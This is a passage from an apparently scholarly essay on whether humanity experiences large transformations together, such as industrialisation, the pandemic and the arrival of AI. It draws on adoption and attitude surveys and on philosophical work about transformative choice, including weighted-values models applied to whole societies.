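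Outside Britain, people could feel the effects without knowing the cause. In 1828 the Bengali newspaper *Samachar Darpan* printed a letter from a widow who had supported her family by spinning cotton. Weavers used to come to her house to buy her yarn, but now they bought imported English yarn, and she and her mother-in-law were going hungry. When she learned how cheap the English yarn was, she felt sorry for the women who had made it. She had thought that everyone in England was rich, but now she concluded that its spinners were so poor that they had to sell their work abroad for almost nothing.

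The widow's letter has nearly everything one would want from a shared experience, including awareness of distant strangers and real sympathy with them, but few or none of the women she sympathized with existed, because machines had spun the yarn. A mill worker in Lancashire who might have returned her sympathy had probably never heard of her.

### The first months of the pandemic

COVID-19 is a much better candidate. By April 2020, governments had told roughly half of the world's people to stay at home, all within a few weeks and for the same reason. Everyone with a phone or a television knew this was happening elsewhere too. People also responded to one another indirectly across borders, which a one-way broadcast doesn't allow. That spring, evening applause for health workers spread from country to country as people saw others doing it and copied them.

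Jay Van Bavel and colleagues surveyed 49,968 people in 67 countries in April and May 2020. In *National identity predicts public health support during a global pandemic* (2022), they report that people who identified more strongly with their nation also said that they kept their distance and washed their hands more, and were more in favour of measures such as closing bars and restaurants. Because people may exaggerate how well they behave, the team also compared national identification before the pandemic with Google's records of how much people moved about after it began, using data from 42 countries. People moved about less in countries where identification had been higher, with a correlation of −0.40.

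A correlation of that size accounts for about 16% of the variation between countries, and countries with strong national feeling differ from others in many ways that could affect how much people travel. The survey results are also correlations. The central finding concerns attachment to the nation, so it doesn't show whether attachment to humanity would have worked just as well. It does suggest that loyalty to a smaller group helped people cooperate against a danger everyone shared. People who stayed at home for the sake of Portugal or New Zealand were also protecting people abroad, whether or not they were thinking about them.

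This isn't evidence of national selfishness, though, because the instructions, the daily figures and most of the help came from national governments. People who wanted to do their part had learned from their own country what that part was. The World Health Organization served humanity as a whole, but it could only advise and had no power to close bars.

People's experiences of the pandemic also differed enormously. In India, the government announced a national lockdown on 24 March 2020 with a few hours' notice, and migrant labourers who had lost their wages and lodgings set out to walk hundreds of miles to their villages. At the same time, office workers in many countries were learning to hold meetings from home. Both groups knew they were living through the pandemic, unlike the Bengali spinner, who could not have said the same of the industrial revolution. But theirs was a shared experience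 only in a rather weak sense.

### Paying into a fund for the world

Perhaps people rarely feel that they belong to humanity because they have no occasion to, and the attachment would show up if they had a reason to act on it. In *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (2011), Nancy Buchan and colleagues tested this in an experiment that used money, with members of the general public in the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran.

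Each person received ten tokens, worth real money, and divided them among three accounts. She kept any tokens she put in the personal account. The experimenters doubled the value of tokens in the local account and split the proceeds equally among her and three other people from her area. They tripled the value of tokens in the world account and split the proceeds among twelve people, made up of her local group and two groups of four from other countries.

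Each token put into the world account earns the most for the group but returns the least to the person who contributes it. A token that a participant keeps is worth one token to her. In the local account it becomes two, of which she gets a quarter, or half a token. In the world account it becomes three, of which she gets a twelfth, or a quarter of a token. So a participant who cares only about her own earnings will keep everything. If all twelve do that, they end up with ten tokens each. If they all put everything into their local accounts, they get twenty each, and if they all put everything into the world account, they get thirty.

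Buchan and colleagues also asked the participants how strongly they felt attached to their local community, their nation and the world. People who identified more with the world put more into the world account. This relationship remained after the researchers accounted for how much each participant expected others to contribute, so greater trust in others does not fully explain it. Identifying with the world was also distinct from holding general opinions about global issues. It seems to be a real attitude that makes some difference to what people do when it costs them something.

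This is encouraging, but the experiment did not make anybody feel more attached to the world, so it can't rule out that some third trait produces both the attachment and the generosity. The sums were also small, and "the world" consisted of eight strangers, whom nobody had reason to resent. With climate change, some contributors would think that others in the group caused the problem and ought to pay for it.

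It also measures something slightly different from shared experience, since a person can feel attached to humanity for years without going through anything with it. People who share an ordeal may form an attachment they didn't have before, and anthropologists have studied ceremonies that seem to have this effect.

### Rites of passage without a guide

The folklorist Arnold van Gennep noticed that ceremonies for birth, coming of age, marriage and death follow a similar order in very different societies. In *The Rites of Passage* (1909) he divided them into three phases. First the ceremony separates people from their previous position. They then go through a period of transition, which he called "liminal" from the Latin for threshold, when they have left the old position but not yet entered the new one. Finally the community receives them back in the new position.

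Victor Turner took up the middle phase in the 1960s, drawing on his fieldwork among the Ndembu of what is now Zambia. For the circumcision rite, men took boys away from their mothers and kept them secluded in a lodge in the bush until they had healed and could return as members of the adult male world. Turner observed that the usual distinctions disappeared in seclusion. The son of a headman was treated no better than anyone else, and the boys often formed a close comradeship that could last long afterwards. He called this feeling of comradeship "communitas".

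Communitas closely resembles the togetherness that most large changes lack, but Turner's description gives a reason to doubt that a whole society in upheaval would acquire it in the same way. The boys became equals because the men running the rite had removed the differences between them. During the pandemic, nobody removed the differences between migrant labourers and office workers, and in the industrial revolution the differences between mill owners and mill hands grew.

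The anthropologist Bjørn Thomassen has done the most to extend the idea of liminality to whole societies. In *The Uses and Meanings of Liminality* (2009), he argues that it can apply to groups and entire civilisations as well as individuals, and can last for a moment or an epoch. A revolution is one example, because the old order no longer holds and a new one has yet to form. He also mentions what Jaspers called the "axial age", between about 800 and 200 BC, when thinkers in China, India, Persia, Palestine and Greece questioned the traditions they had inherited. Jaspers hoped it could serve as the common past that humanity otherwise lacks. People can't have experienced it together at the time, because Confucius and the Hebrew prophets had never heard of each other.

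Thomassen acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A Ndembu boy may have been terrified, but everyone around him knew what he would become, and the men in charge had earned their nearly complete authority over the boys by going through the same passage themselves. Nobody in a society in upheaval knows what it will become or has been through the change before. Thomassen thinks this is dangerous because people who are lost will look for a guide, and somebody will usually come forward claiming to have seen the future. That person may also want to prolong the upheaval, since he will be less important once it ends.

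The last phase tends to be missing too. Nobody announced the end of the industrial revolution. The World Health Organization declared the COVID-19 emergency over in May 2023, but by then most people had decided for themselves, at different times, that it had ended, and few of them marked the occasion.

A single society can sometimes learn from others that have already been through a similar change. Between 1871 and 1873, about half of Japan's new government toured the United States and Europe to see how industrialised countries ran their factories, schools and parliaments. What they learned was useful, even though Japan was not going to turn into Britain and the British had gained no special wisdom from industrialising. Humanity as a whole has no one further along to visit, although people who compare it to an adolescent assume that there are adults somewhere.

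## Are people living through the arrival of advanced AI together?

Advanced AI is reaching people much less evenly than the COVID-19 pandemic did. The pandemic reached almost everyone within weeks, and people knew that others were going through it too. Most of the world's adults don't use advanced AI yet, and some of the people it may have affected most, such as graduates who never got a first job, can't tell whether AI was part of the reason.

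### Who is using it

Microsoft publishes the broadest estimate of who uses generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or code). It estimated that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in June 2026, according to Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. The United States ranked 21st with 33.0%, according to Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18*. Microsoft also compares a richer "Global North" with a poorer "Global South". The table combines Infobae's figures with earlier ones from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

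| Period | Global North | Global South | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% |

AI use has grown by about a quarter in both the North and the South since early 2025, so people in the North are still roughly 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in the South. Microsoft calls this a widening gap, and the difference in percentage points has grown. Only about two-thirds of people in the South use the internet at all, compared with nine in ten in the North.

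These figures are estimates by Microsoft, which sells AI. The company starts with anonymised records from its own products and adjusts them for the devices people use in each country (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*). The estimates count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day, and they exclude children and people over 64. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

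OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one in seven of the world's 8.3 billion people, but Microsoft's 18.8% works out to only about a billion users across all companies' products. Some of OpenAI's users are outside Microsoft's age range, some people have more than one account, and Microsoft may be missing people who only use a phone. By either count, most people are not using generative AI.

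Surveys give much higher numbers. In the *Google / Ipsos Multi-Country AI Survey 2026*, about two in three respondents across 21 countries said they had used an AI tool. Part of the difference comes from whom researchers ask. Microsoft estimated that 19.1% of working-age people in Brazil were using AI in early 2026, while 32% of the country's internet users said they had used generative AI in 2025. Exame's *17,8% do mundo já usa IA no trabalho* (2026) warns against treating the two as equivalent, since many Brazilians aren't internet users.

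National averages also hide big differences within countries. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that people in Singapore used Claude, the company's chatbot, 4.6 times as much as the country's working-age population would predict, while people in Nigeria used it 0.2 times as much. Yet Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026) reports a World Bank finding that Nigeria's formal businesses adopt AI at rates comparable to those of American businesses. Both can be true, because most Nigerians work outside formal businesses. An accountant in Lagos may therefore experience AI more like an accountant in Chicago than like a food trader in her own city.

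AI use also varies by age and occupation. In early 2025, Pew Research Center found that 58% of Americans under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 10% of those aged 65 or over. Use of Claude is concentrated in a few kinds of work, mostly programming. Anthropic counted more than 3,000 distinct work tasks in its January 2026 index, and the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations it sampled. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of American firms using AI, as measured by the Census Bureau's survey question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

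Adoption figures don't show who has been affected, though, because a technology can also affect people who never use it. For example, the Bengali widow who lost her living to English yarn had never used a spinning machine.

### The graduates who weren't hired

Young workers in the United States may be in a similar position. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do, with software development and customer service near the top. Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 6%, while employment of older workers in the same occupations rose 6% to 9%. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, put young people's employment in the most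 exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, but did not find that AI was putting workers in general out of a job.

They suggest this is because AI can replace knowledge from books and courses more easily than knowledge gained on the job. New graduates have mostly the first kind.

It is far from certain that AI is the cause. American interest rates rose steeply from March 2022, and technology companies that had overhired during the pandemic stopped hiring. That would have hurt junior programmers even without ChatGPT. The decline also started when few firms were using AI for much. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations in Denmark to official records, and found next to no effect on earnings or hours. And the number of software developers in the United States grew by 8.5% in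 2025, to a record 2.2 million, according to Microsoft.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues address some of this by comparing young workers in the same firm, so a general hiring freeze at one company can't produce the gap. The gap also remains when they leave out technology companies. But firms short of money might still have cut junior programmers before junior nurses for reasons unrelated to AI. The Danish result isn't decisive either, because it covers an earlier period and people who already had jobs. AI seems a plausible partial cause, but economists with millions of payroll records have not managed to isolate its effect.

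A graduate with forty unanswered job applications cannot isolate AI's effect on her search. The firm that might have hired her may never have made a decision about AI; perhaps a manager just didn't get round to advertising the post. Meanwhile, a 45-year-old programmer in the same city may be having the best years of his career, and he knows exactly which AI tools have helped him.

### What people say they feel

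In spring 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that in the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. Older people, women and people with less education were especially likely to be mainly concerned. *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (Axios, 2025) reports that about half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians. When Pew surveyed 3,488 Americans again in June 2026, 52% were mainly concerned and 9% were mainly excited.

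Pew asks people to weigh one feeling against the other, while the polling company Ipsos asks separately whether products and services that use AI make them nervous and whether they make them excited. Averaged over 32 countries in 2026, 50% said they were nervous, as Ipsos reports in *The British reserve*, and almost as many said they were excited. In Ipsos' regional figures, 64% of people in the Asia-Pacific countries were excited and 52% were nervous. Those figures add up to 116%, so at least 16% must have been both. In North America, 29% were excited and 65% were nervous.

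Anthropic's interviews suggest the same. During one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to talk to a version of Claude about their hopes and fears, and 80,508 people in 159 countries did (*What 81,000 people want from AI*, 2026). According to Sim, Anthropic found that hope and alarm mostly coexisted in the same person rather than dividing people into opposing camps.

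All three samples leave out people who matter to this question. Pew did not include China or any of the world's poorest countries. Ipsos relies largely on online panels, which in poorer countries over-represent people who are urban, educated and well off. Anthropic interviewed its own customers, which excluded people who avoid AI, can't get it or prefer a competitor's, and people who dislike talking to chatbots presumably declined. The farmer who lost her land to decisions made by machines abroad would be missing from at least two of the three.

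### Gradual or abrupt

How fast AI arrives may affect whether people can experience its arrival as a single event. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to take decades. They compare AI to electricity, which was "normal" in their sense even though it changed nearly everything. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, using those products, and reorganising organisations around them. Progress in the laboratory can speed up the early steps without doing much for the last. Many factory owners at first just replaced their steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came some forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

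*AI 2027* (2025), by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a much faster course. In their scenario, AI systems take over AI research during 2027, each generation helps build the next, and by the end of the year the systems are far more capable than any human. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented this as one concrete way things could go and did not claim to know the dates.

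So far, the evidence on use fits a gradual spread better, though it can't settle the question. In Microsoft's data, the share of the world's working-age people who use AI rose by one percentage point in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would take nearly eight more years to reach half. Use is also often shallow. Microsoft found that people handed over a task completely in fewer than 10% of the workplace interactions it analysed, according to Exame. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors could accept all of this, because their scenario depends on what happens inside a few AI companies, and counting chatbot users would give little warning of that.

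If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the arrival of AI will probably feel to most people the way industrialisation did. One person's job changes in 2026 and another's in 2041, and neither has much reason to connect the two. More people would experience an abrupt arrival as a single event. Ipsos has some evidence that people notice sudden change. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that attitudes jumped between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT appeared, and have hardly moved since. AI systems have improved enormously since 2023, but there has been no second moment when everybody found out at once.

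But AI's abilities can change abruptly without abruptly changing anyone's life. In *AI 2027* the crucial advances happen in secret, and the public learns about the most powerful system through a leak to a newspaper. At that point people would have the news in common. It might shock them, and they might protest in the streets, but a person in a village without reliable electricity would still be going through something very different from an engineer at the company that built the system.

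Rapid change also makes it harder for people to come to see themselves as a group. English workers needed decades of unions, newspapers and failed strikes before they thought of themselves as one class. People who had only a few months might all experience the same change without having time to develop that kind of shared identity.

### A shared experience, or a shared worry?

To share an experience, people need a common object, some awareness of one another, and a sense that what is happening is "ours". AI partly provides the common object. Unlike the industrial revolution, it has had a name from the start, and most people know it. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 34% had heard or read a lot about AI and 47% a little, though 14% had heard nothing. In a 2026 Ipsos survey, 54% of respondents said that products and services using AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three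 to five years.

But people can use "AI" to mean very different things. One person thinks of a chatbot that helps with her English, and another of the software that rejected his loan. The chatbots people use also vary by country. The Chinese company DeepSeek is strongest in China and in countries such as Russia, Cuba and Belarus, according to Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*. And people mostly encounter AI in private. Everyone who watches a broadcast sees the same pictures, but two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers, and neither sees the other's. A launch or an accident that fills the news everywhere can draw people's attention to the same event, but only for a day or two.

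Mutual awareness is harder to judge, because these surveys asked people what they felt and not what they thought others were feeling. In Anthropic's study, more than 80,000 people each talked alone with Claude about their hopes and fears in the same week, but The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* points out that none of them knew each other. They couldn't find out what the others had said until the following March, and then only from the summary Anthropic chose to publish. People also discuss AI with friends, at work and online, and those conversations must do more to make them aware of one another than any survey does, but they tend to be among people in similar positions.

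The evidence is weakest for a shared sense that this change is "ours". The essays in *The Ultimate Team-Up*, by Smart, Vivancos and colleagues, are full of the word "we". John Smart, who studies accelerating technological change, writes that "we are now working with our AIs" on a new stage of evolution, and also that "we" are all at different stages of adapting to it. The first "we" can hardly include people who have never used a chatbot. Surveys suggest that many people see AI as a contest with winners and losers. In June 2026, 43% of Americans told Pew it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, and 51% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. In Anthropic's own polling, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

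There is also some evidence of common ground. Anthropic's poll found that Americans' views of AI don't divide much by party, region or education, which is unusual in American politics. And if hope and alarm usually coexist in the same person, people who feel more of one can understand people who feel more of the other. Both would make it easier for people to feel they are going through this together, but neither shows that they already do. During the pandemic people at least knew what their part was, whereas nobody has told a nurse in Manila what her part is in the arrival of AI.

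Half of a population can be nervous about AI, each person alone and about something different, so widespread worry doesn't mean that humanity is going through its arrival together. A translator may worry about her income, a father about his son's homework, and a researcher that AI will kill everyone. All three would tell Ipsos that AI makes them nervous. Even Arendt's negative solidarity requires people to recognise a common danger, and a count of nervous people doesn't show that they do.

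Worry is also mostly about what hasn't happened yet, so people can worry about AI before they've experienced any of the change. The worry can become shared if they tell each other about it and the responses change how they feel. Suppose the translator goes to a union meeting about AI and learns that illustrators and call-centre staff have been losing work in the same way. She now has people who worry about the same thing and respond to her, and a reason to say "we". But she shares the worry only with the people at the meeting, perhaps sixty of them.

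## Can a society rationally choose to be transformed?

A translator who worries about AI and a colleague who can't wait for it are both judging a life they haven't lived yet. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience gives reason to doubt that either of them can do this rationally. Her argument is about individuals and their own lives, and many philosophers reject it even for individuals. If it also holds for whole societies, people may have no rational way to decide together on the largest changes.

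### Paul's argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, considers a couple deciding whether to have a first child. As guides for prospective parents recommend, they imagine what having a child would be like for them, compare it with remaining childless, and choose whichever seems better. Paul argues that choosing this way isn't rational, whichever option they pick.

She relies on decision theory, the standard account of rational choice. To assess an act A, you list its possible outcomes, estimate the probability of each outcome o if you perform the act, and put a value on each. The expected value of the act is

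EV(A) = Σ P(o | A) × V(o),

and the rational choice is the act with the highest total. Paul allows the probabilities and values to be rough, as they are in real life. But the couple need some basis for the values, and she thinks they have none.

To explain why, she borrows Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. When Mary first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Until then she can't tell whether it will delight or terrify her, so she can't put a value on it. Paul thinks people without children are in the same position, even if they have looked after other people's babies, because having a child of their own is a different kind of experience. Any value they assign to it might be about right, but only by luck.

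Decision theorists have rules for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. The cautious "maximin" rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an unfamiliar restaurant in the American Midwest, that might mean ordering the steak, because you know that bad seafood is worse than bad steak. Paul points out that such rules still require you to assign values to the outcomes. If you are choosing breakfast by taste and have never tried Vegemite or anything similar, maximin can't help, because you don't know how bad the worst case would be.

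Even if the couple could find out what parenthood would be like, becoming parents might change their values. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, treats the question of which preferences to judge by as a separate problem that Paul raises. A woman who treasures her free weekends may stop caring about them once she is a mother. She would be giving up something important by her present values but not by her later ones.

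### Replies and Paul's answers

Paul argues that the couple can't learn what having a child would be like by asking parents, because nobody can learn what an experience is like from a description, however thorough. The couple could instead ignore what it would be like for them and go by statistics on how satisfied parents are. When Paul was writing, many surveys suggested that parents with children at home were on average less satisfied with their lives than other people, though the results were mixed. On those figures, Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy, would have to remain childless. If the figures were reversed, Anne, who expects motherhood to make her miserable, would have to have a child. Paul finds both conclusions bizarre. She thinks prospective parents have to choose between deciding rationally and taking account of their own feelings.

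Statistics about other people may not apply to you either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example based on Sarah Moss's work. Suppose half of the people who give birth describe it as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't simply assume that she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. With parenthood, nobody knows which differences between people matter in this way.

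Other philosophers think new experiences are rarely as new as Paul suggests. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that resemblances to familiar experiences give us partial knowledge of new ones, which is often enough to estimate how much we would like them. Elizabeth Harman gives the example of someone who has some idea of parenthood from helping to raise a much younger sibling. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination could start from babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood. Nomy Arpaly says the trouble is that our imaginations are poor and miss details, even ones we could work out. For example, few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, it would be cold by the time it reached the stomach.

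Paul replies to Harman that anyone who really learned what parenthood is like by raising a sibling had already had the transformative experience. That may be true, but the more often people learn this way, the fewer choices Paul's argument covers. Chang thinks experiences as new as Paul's definition requires are very rare.

It may also be possible to know that something is good without knowing what it is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but nobody can describe it. Looking seems rational. Rachel McKinnon argues that a trans person whose present life is bad enough can rationally decide to transition without knowing what life afterwards will be like. Paul replies that these people aren't choosing on the basis of what the experience will be like. She also thinks that to choose authentically, a person has to value the outcome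 for herself rather than rely on other people's reports.

Paul seems to be right about the method the couple used, but her argument doesn't show that they can't choose rationally. She accepts that people can decide on other grounds, as they often did in the past when they needed an heir or more help on the farm. In her 2014 book she suggests choosing a transformative experience in order to discover what it is like and who you will become. One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that this can seem the wrong sort of reason when the choice involves another person, such as the child. That reason also doesn't help anyone choose between two transformative options.

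### From a couple to a country

In *Can We Make Rational Decisions to Transition to Justice?*, the political philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy applies Paul's argument to people moving from autocracy to democracy. If life in a democracy is unlike anything they have known, they can't tell whether they will value it, so by Paul's standards their decision isn't rational. Krishnamurthy suggests several ways to avoid this conclusion. People may already have made decisions democratically in their families or with their neighbours, and know whether they like it. They may owe democracy to one another because it protects human rights, whatever it is like to live in. And they can look at how people found the change in countries that started from a similar position.

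The experience of small-scale democracy is only a rough guide to what large-scale democracy is like. Somebody who enjoys a meeting of thirty neighbours, where everyone can speak and see what difference it makes, could still find an election with thirty million voters infuriating. Her vote will almost never decide anything, and she may be on the losing side for twenty years.

Krishnamurthy's argument from what people owe each other is more persuasive, and it applies better to countries than to couples. It would be strange for Sally to disregard her own feelings about motherhood, but not for a health ministry to disregard how the minister imagines a new vaccination programme would feel. Governments decide on behalf of people whose feelings differ, so they routinely rely on death rates, incomes and rights. The impersonal way of choosing that Paul finds bizarre for parents is therefore fairly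 normal in public life. It could still serve a country badly if the change altered what people cared about so much that the old statistics no longer measured anything important to them.

Comparing countries also helps, within limits. In 1989, Poles could study Spain, which had become a democracy after Franco died in 1975. But Spain had not had to replace a centrally planned economy as well, and nobody could be sure how much that difference would matter, which is the same problem Moss raises about comparisons between mothers.

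Choosing democracy also doesn't guarantee getting it. Carel and Kidd observe that a couple can only decide to try to have a child, because either of them may be infertile. Egyptians overthrew their president in 2011 and elected a new one in 2012, but the army removed him in 2013. Carel and Kidd add that many people's lives are too unstable for the kind of deliberation Paul describes. Someone deciding whether to flee across a border often can't list the possible outcomes. People in the middle of a revolution may be in a similar position.

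In discussing Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union, the political scientist Peter Allen credits the philosopher Eric Schliesser with the term "collective transformative experiences" for cases where voters as a group face a transformative choice. Allen argues that people in Britain had little idea what leaving would involve until it was under way, which resembles the epistemic side of a transformative experience. The country's identity in relation to the rest of the world also changed in ways that had been unclear beforehand, which he compares to the personal side.

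The comparison between Brexit and epistemic transformation is convincing, because no member state had ever left the EU. Greenland had left the European Economic Community in 1985, largely over fishing, but it was a self-governing part of Denmark with about 50,000 inhabitants. The comparison with personal transformation is weaker, because a country's standing in the world isn't a core preference of anyone in it. Polls suggest that most people who had voted Leave or Remain still supported the same side years later.

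People did come to see themselves differently, though. Within a couple of years, well before the country left in January 2020, many Britons were calling themselves Leavers or Remainers, which few had done before the campaign. This fits Chang's distinction between being transformed by what follows from a choice and being transformed by the choice itself. In one of her examples, a Hollywood plastic surgeon gives up her wealth to become a volunteer doctor in a war zone, and the decision alone may change who she is. A referendum can perhaps change a country in the same way.

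Allen also includes decisions that politicians make for everyone, such as those on climate change. Most of the people who undergo these transformations didn't choose them. He concludes that voters should give politicians more flexibility and compassion. That seems fair to politicians, but their ignorance is also a reason for them to move in reversible steps, as Edna Ullmann-Margalit advised for big personal decisions.

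Allen ends by quoting Paul's advice to choose in order to discover who you will become. That advice is harder to accept for a country than for a person. Someone curious about parenthood can act on her own curiosity, but the 48% of voters who chose Remain in the Brexit referendum hadn't agreed to find out who they would become outside the EU.

### When nobody has gone first

Before joining the European Union, Poland could look at how membership had changed Spain. Before leaving, Britain could at least look at Greenland, which had left the EU's predecessor in 1985. If the whole world is about to be transformed, nobody can look at another world that has already been through it.

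Paul briefly imagines a perfect duplicate of yourself who has had a child and reports back. She thinks the duplicate probably couldn't teach you what having a child is like, but if it told you what value to put on each outcome, you could use those values to decide rationally. She dismisses the idea as science fiction. But a country can have a very imperfect duplicate in a neighbour with a similar history. Humanity's duplicate would be a second Earth with the same people, where the change took place fifty years ago. There isn't one, so we can't count how many humanities were glad of the change or judge which of them ours resembles.

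A society could let some people go first, but being transformed while everyone else stays the same differs from being transformed along with everyone else. The first person in a town to own a car finds the roads empty. Once all her neighbours have cars, she sits in traffic, and the shop she used to walk to has closed. Her early enthusiasm was justified, but the town could learn very little from it about its own future. A country that automated most of its work while the rest of the world carried on as before might be an equally misleading example, though it could still show whether the machines were safe and how quickly people learned to use them.

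History is another substitute. The agricultural and industrial revolutions offer some evidence about, for instance, how long ordinary people may wait for higher wages. But these are only two cases, and the first farmers left no written account of whether they preferred farming to hunting.

People still wouldn't be as ignorant as Mary. They don't need to have lived in a world without malaria to know that it would be good for fewer children to die of it. They also know enough about famine and tyranny to avoid options that are likely to lead to them. Paul's objection to maximin doesn't apply where the worst outcomes are of a familiar kind, though it does apply to questions such as whether people would find a life without work fulfilling or empty. Humanity's best reasons for or against a transformation will therefore mostly be about benefits and harms that people already understand, and will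 leave out much of what would make the change a transformation.

### Weighing present and later values

Even if people could predict how they would come to feel, they would still have to decide how much weight to give their present and later values. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew says he spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child and then wrote a book on how to make such choices. He proposes that a person should think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves with different values, and that the self who makes the decision does so on behalf of them all.

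She scores each option by taking a weighted average of how those selves value it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives the example of someone who now values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8. If he adopts, he will come to value parenthood at 128. If he gives his present self three times as much weight as his future self, parenthood scores (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38. The child-free life scores 12, because his values won't change if he doesn't adopt. So he should adopt, even though he now prefers not to.

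Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to decide how much weight to give each of their selves. They should normally give every self some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent, and they may owe more to a self who made sacrifices for them or whom the decision will affect most. Beyond that, they can favour the selves they identify with.

He compares the problem to a state choosing for citizens with different values, so his method is easy to apply to a society. For example, the people of an island might be deciding whether to build a causeway to the mainland. They like knowing everyone they meet, so they score life without the causeway at 6 and life with it at 4. If they built it, they would get used to the hospital, the university and the visitors, and would then score life without it at 3 and life with it at 9.

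| Whose values | Stay as they are | Build the causeway |
|---|---|---|
| The islanders now | 6 | 4 |
| The islanders later, if they build | 3 | 9 |

Let w be the weight of present values, so that later values have a weight of 1 − w. If both sets of values count towards both options, the causeway wins when

4w + 9(1 − w) > 6w + 3(1 − w),

which means when w is less than 0.75. Present values could count for nearly three times as much as later ones, and the islanders should still build.

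Pettigrew's own method is a little less favourable to change. For each option, he counts only the selves who would exist if it were chosen. If the islanders never build the causeway, nobody will ever score the old life at 3, so staying keeps its score of 6. The causeway then scores higher only when w is less than 0.6. This seems the better way to count, since it is odd to lower an option's score because of values that nobody would hold if it were chosen.

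Suppose instead that only half of the islanders adapt to the new life, and that the other half later score staying at 6 and the causeway at 2. The average later scores are then 4.5 for staying and 5.5 for the causeway. If present and later values have equal weight, staying scores (6 + 4.5) ÷ 2 = 5.25 and the causeway scores (4 + 5.5) ÷ 2 = 4.75. On Pettigrew's way of counting, staying wins by 6 to 4.75. When everyone adapted, the causeway won at equal weights on either method. The islanders therefore need to know how many will adapt, and they may have no way of finding out before they build.

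The average also doesn't show that half the islanders end up at 9 and half at 2. In a single life, good years can make up for bad ones because the same person lives through both, but an islander at 2 gets nothing from her neighbour's 9. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. For a society, some of them really are other people, and an average allows some people to be made worse off so that others gain. Weights don't settle whether those who would lose should be able to refuse, which is a question about consent.

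The scores must also mean the same thing for different people, so that one islander's 9 is better than another's 6. The present islanders set the weights, although their grandchildren will live with the result. Pettigrew warns that his way of setting weights, under which they always add up to one, may be implausible when the options contain different numbers of selves. He is writing about one person's life, but a causeway could easily double the island's population.

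### Will people be glad afterwards?

People who favour a major change often say that everyone will be grateful for it later. Elizabeth Harman calls the individual version of this argument "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. It works well enough when someone is deciding whether to go for a run on a cold evening.

Pettigrew adapts one of her examples to show where it fails. Deborah wants a child but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, a risk she can avoid by waiting three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one. She will be glad she did it, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

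The same difficulty arises for governments. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may "nudge" people, by changing how it presents a choice, towards an option that they would afterwards judge had made them better off. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that a government could nudge a contentedly childless person into adopting, and the nudge would pass this test because she had come to love the child. Her approval is a result of the nudge, so it can't be what makes the nudge legitimate.

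Asking people both before and after a change whether they prefer it isn't enough either. In another of Pettigrew's examples, someone values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120. As a parent, he would value them at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, but becoming a parent would take him from a life he values at 120 to one he values at 12. A society could make the same mistake. In a town rebuilt around the car, many people may have wanted cars and may now hate the idea of giving them up, even though they were happier when they could walk everywhere.

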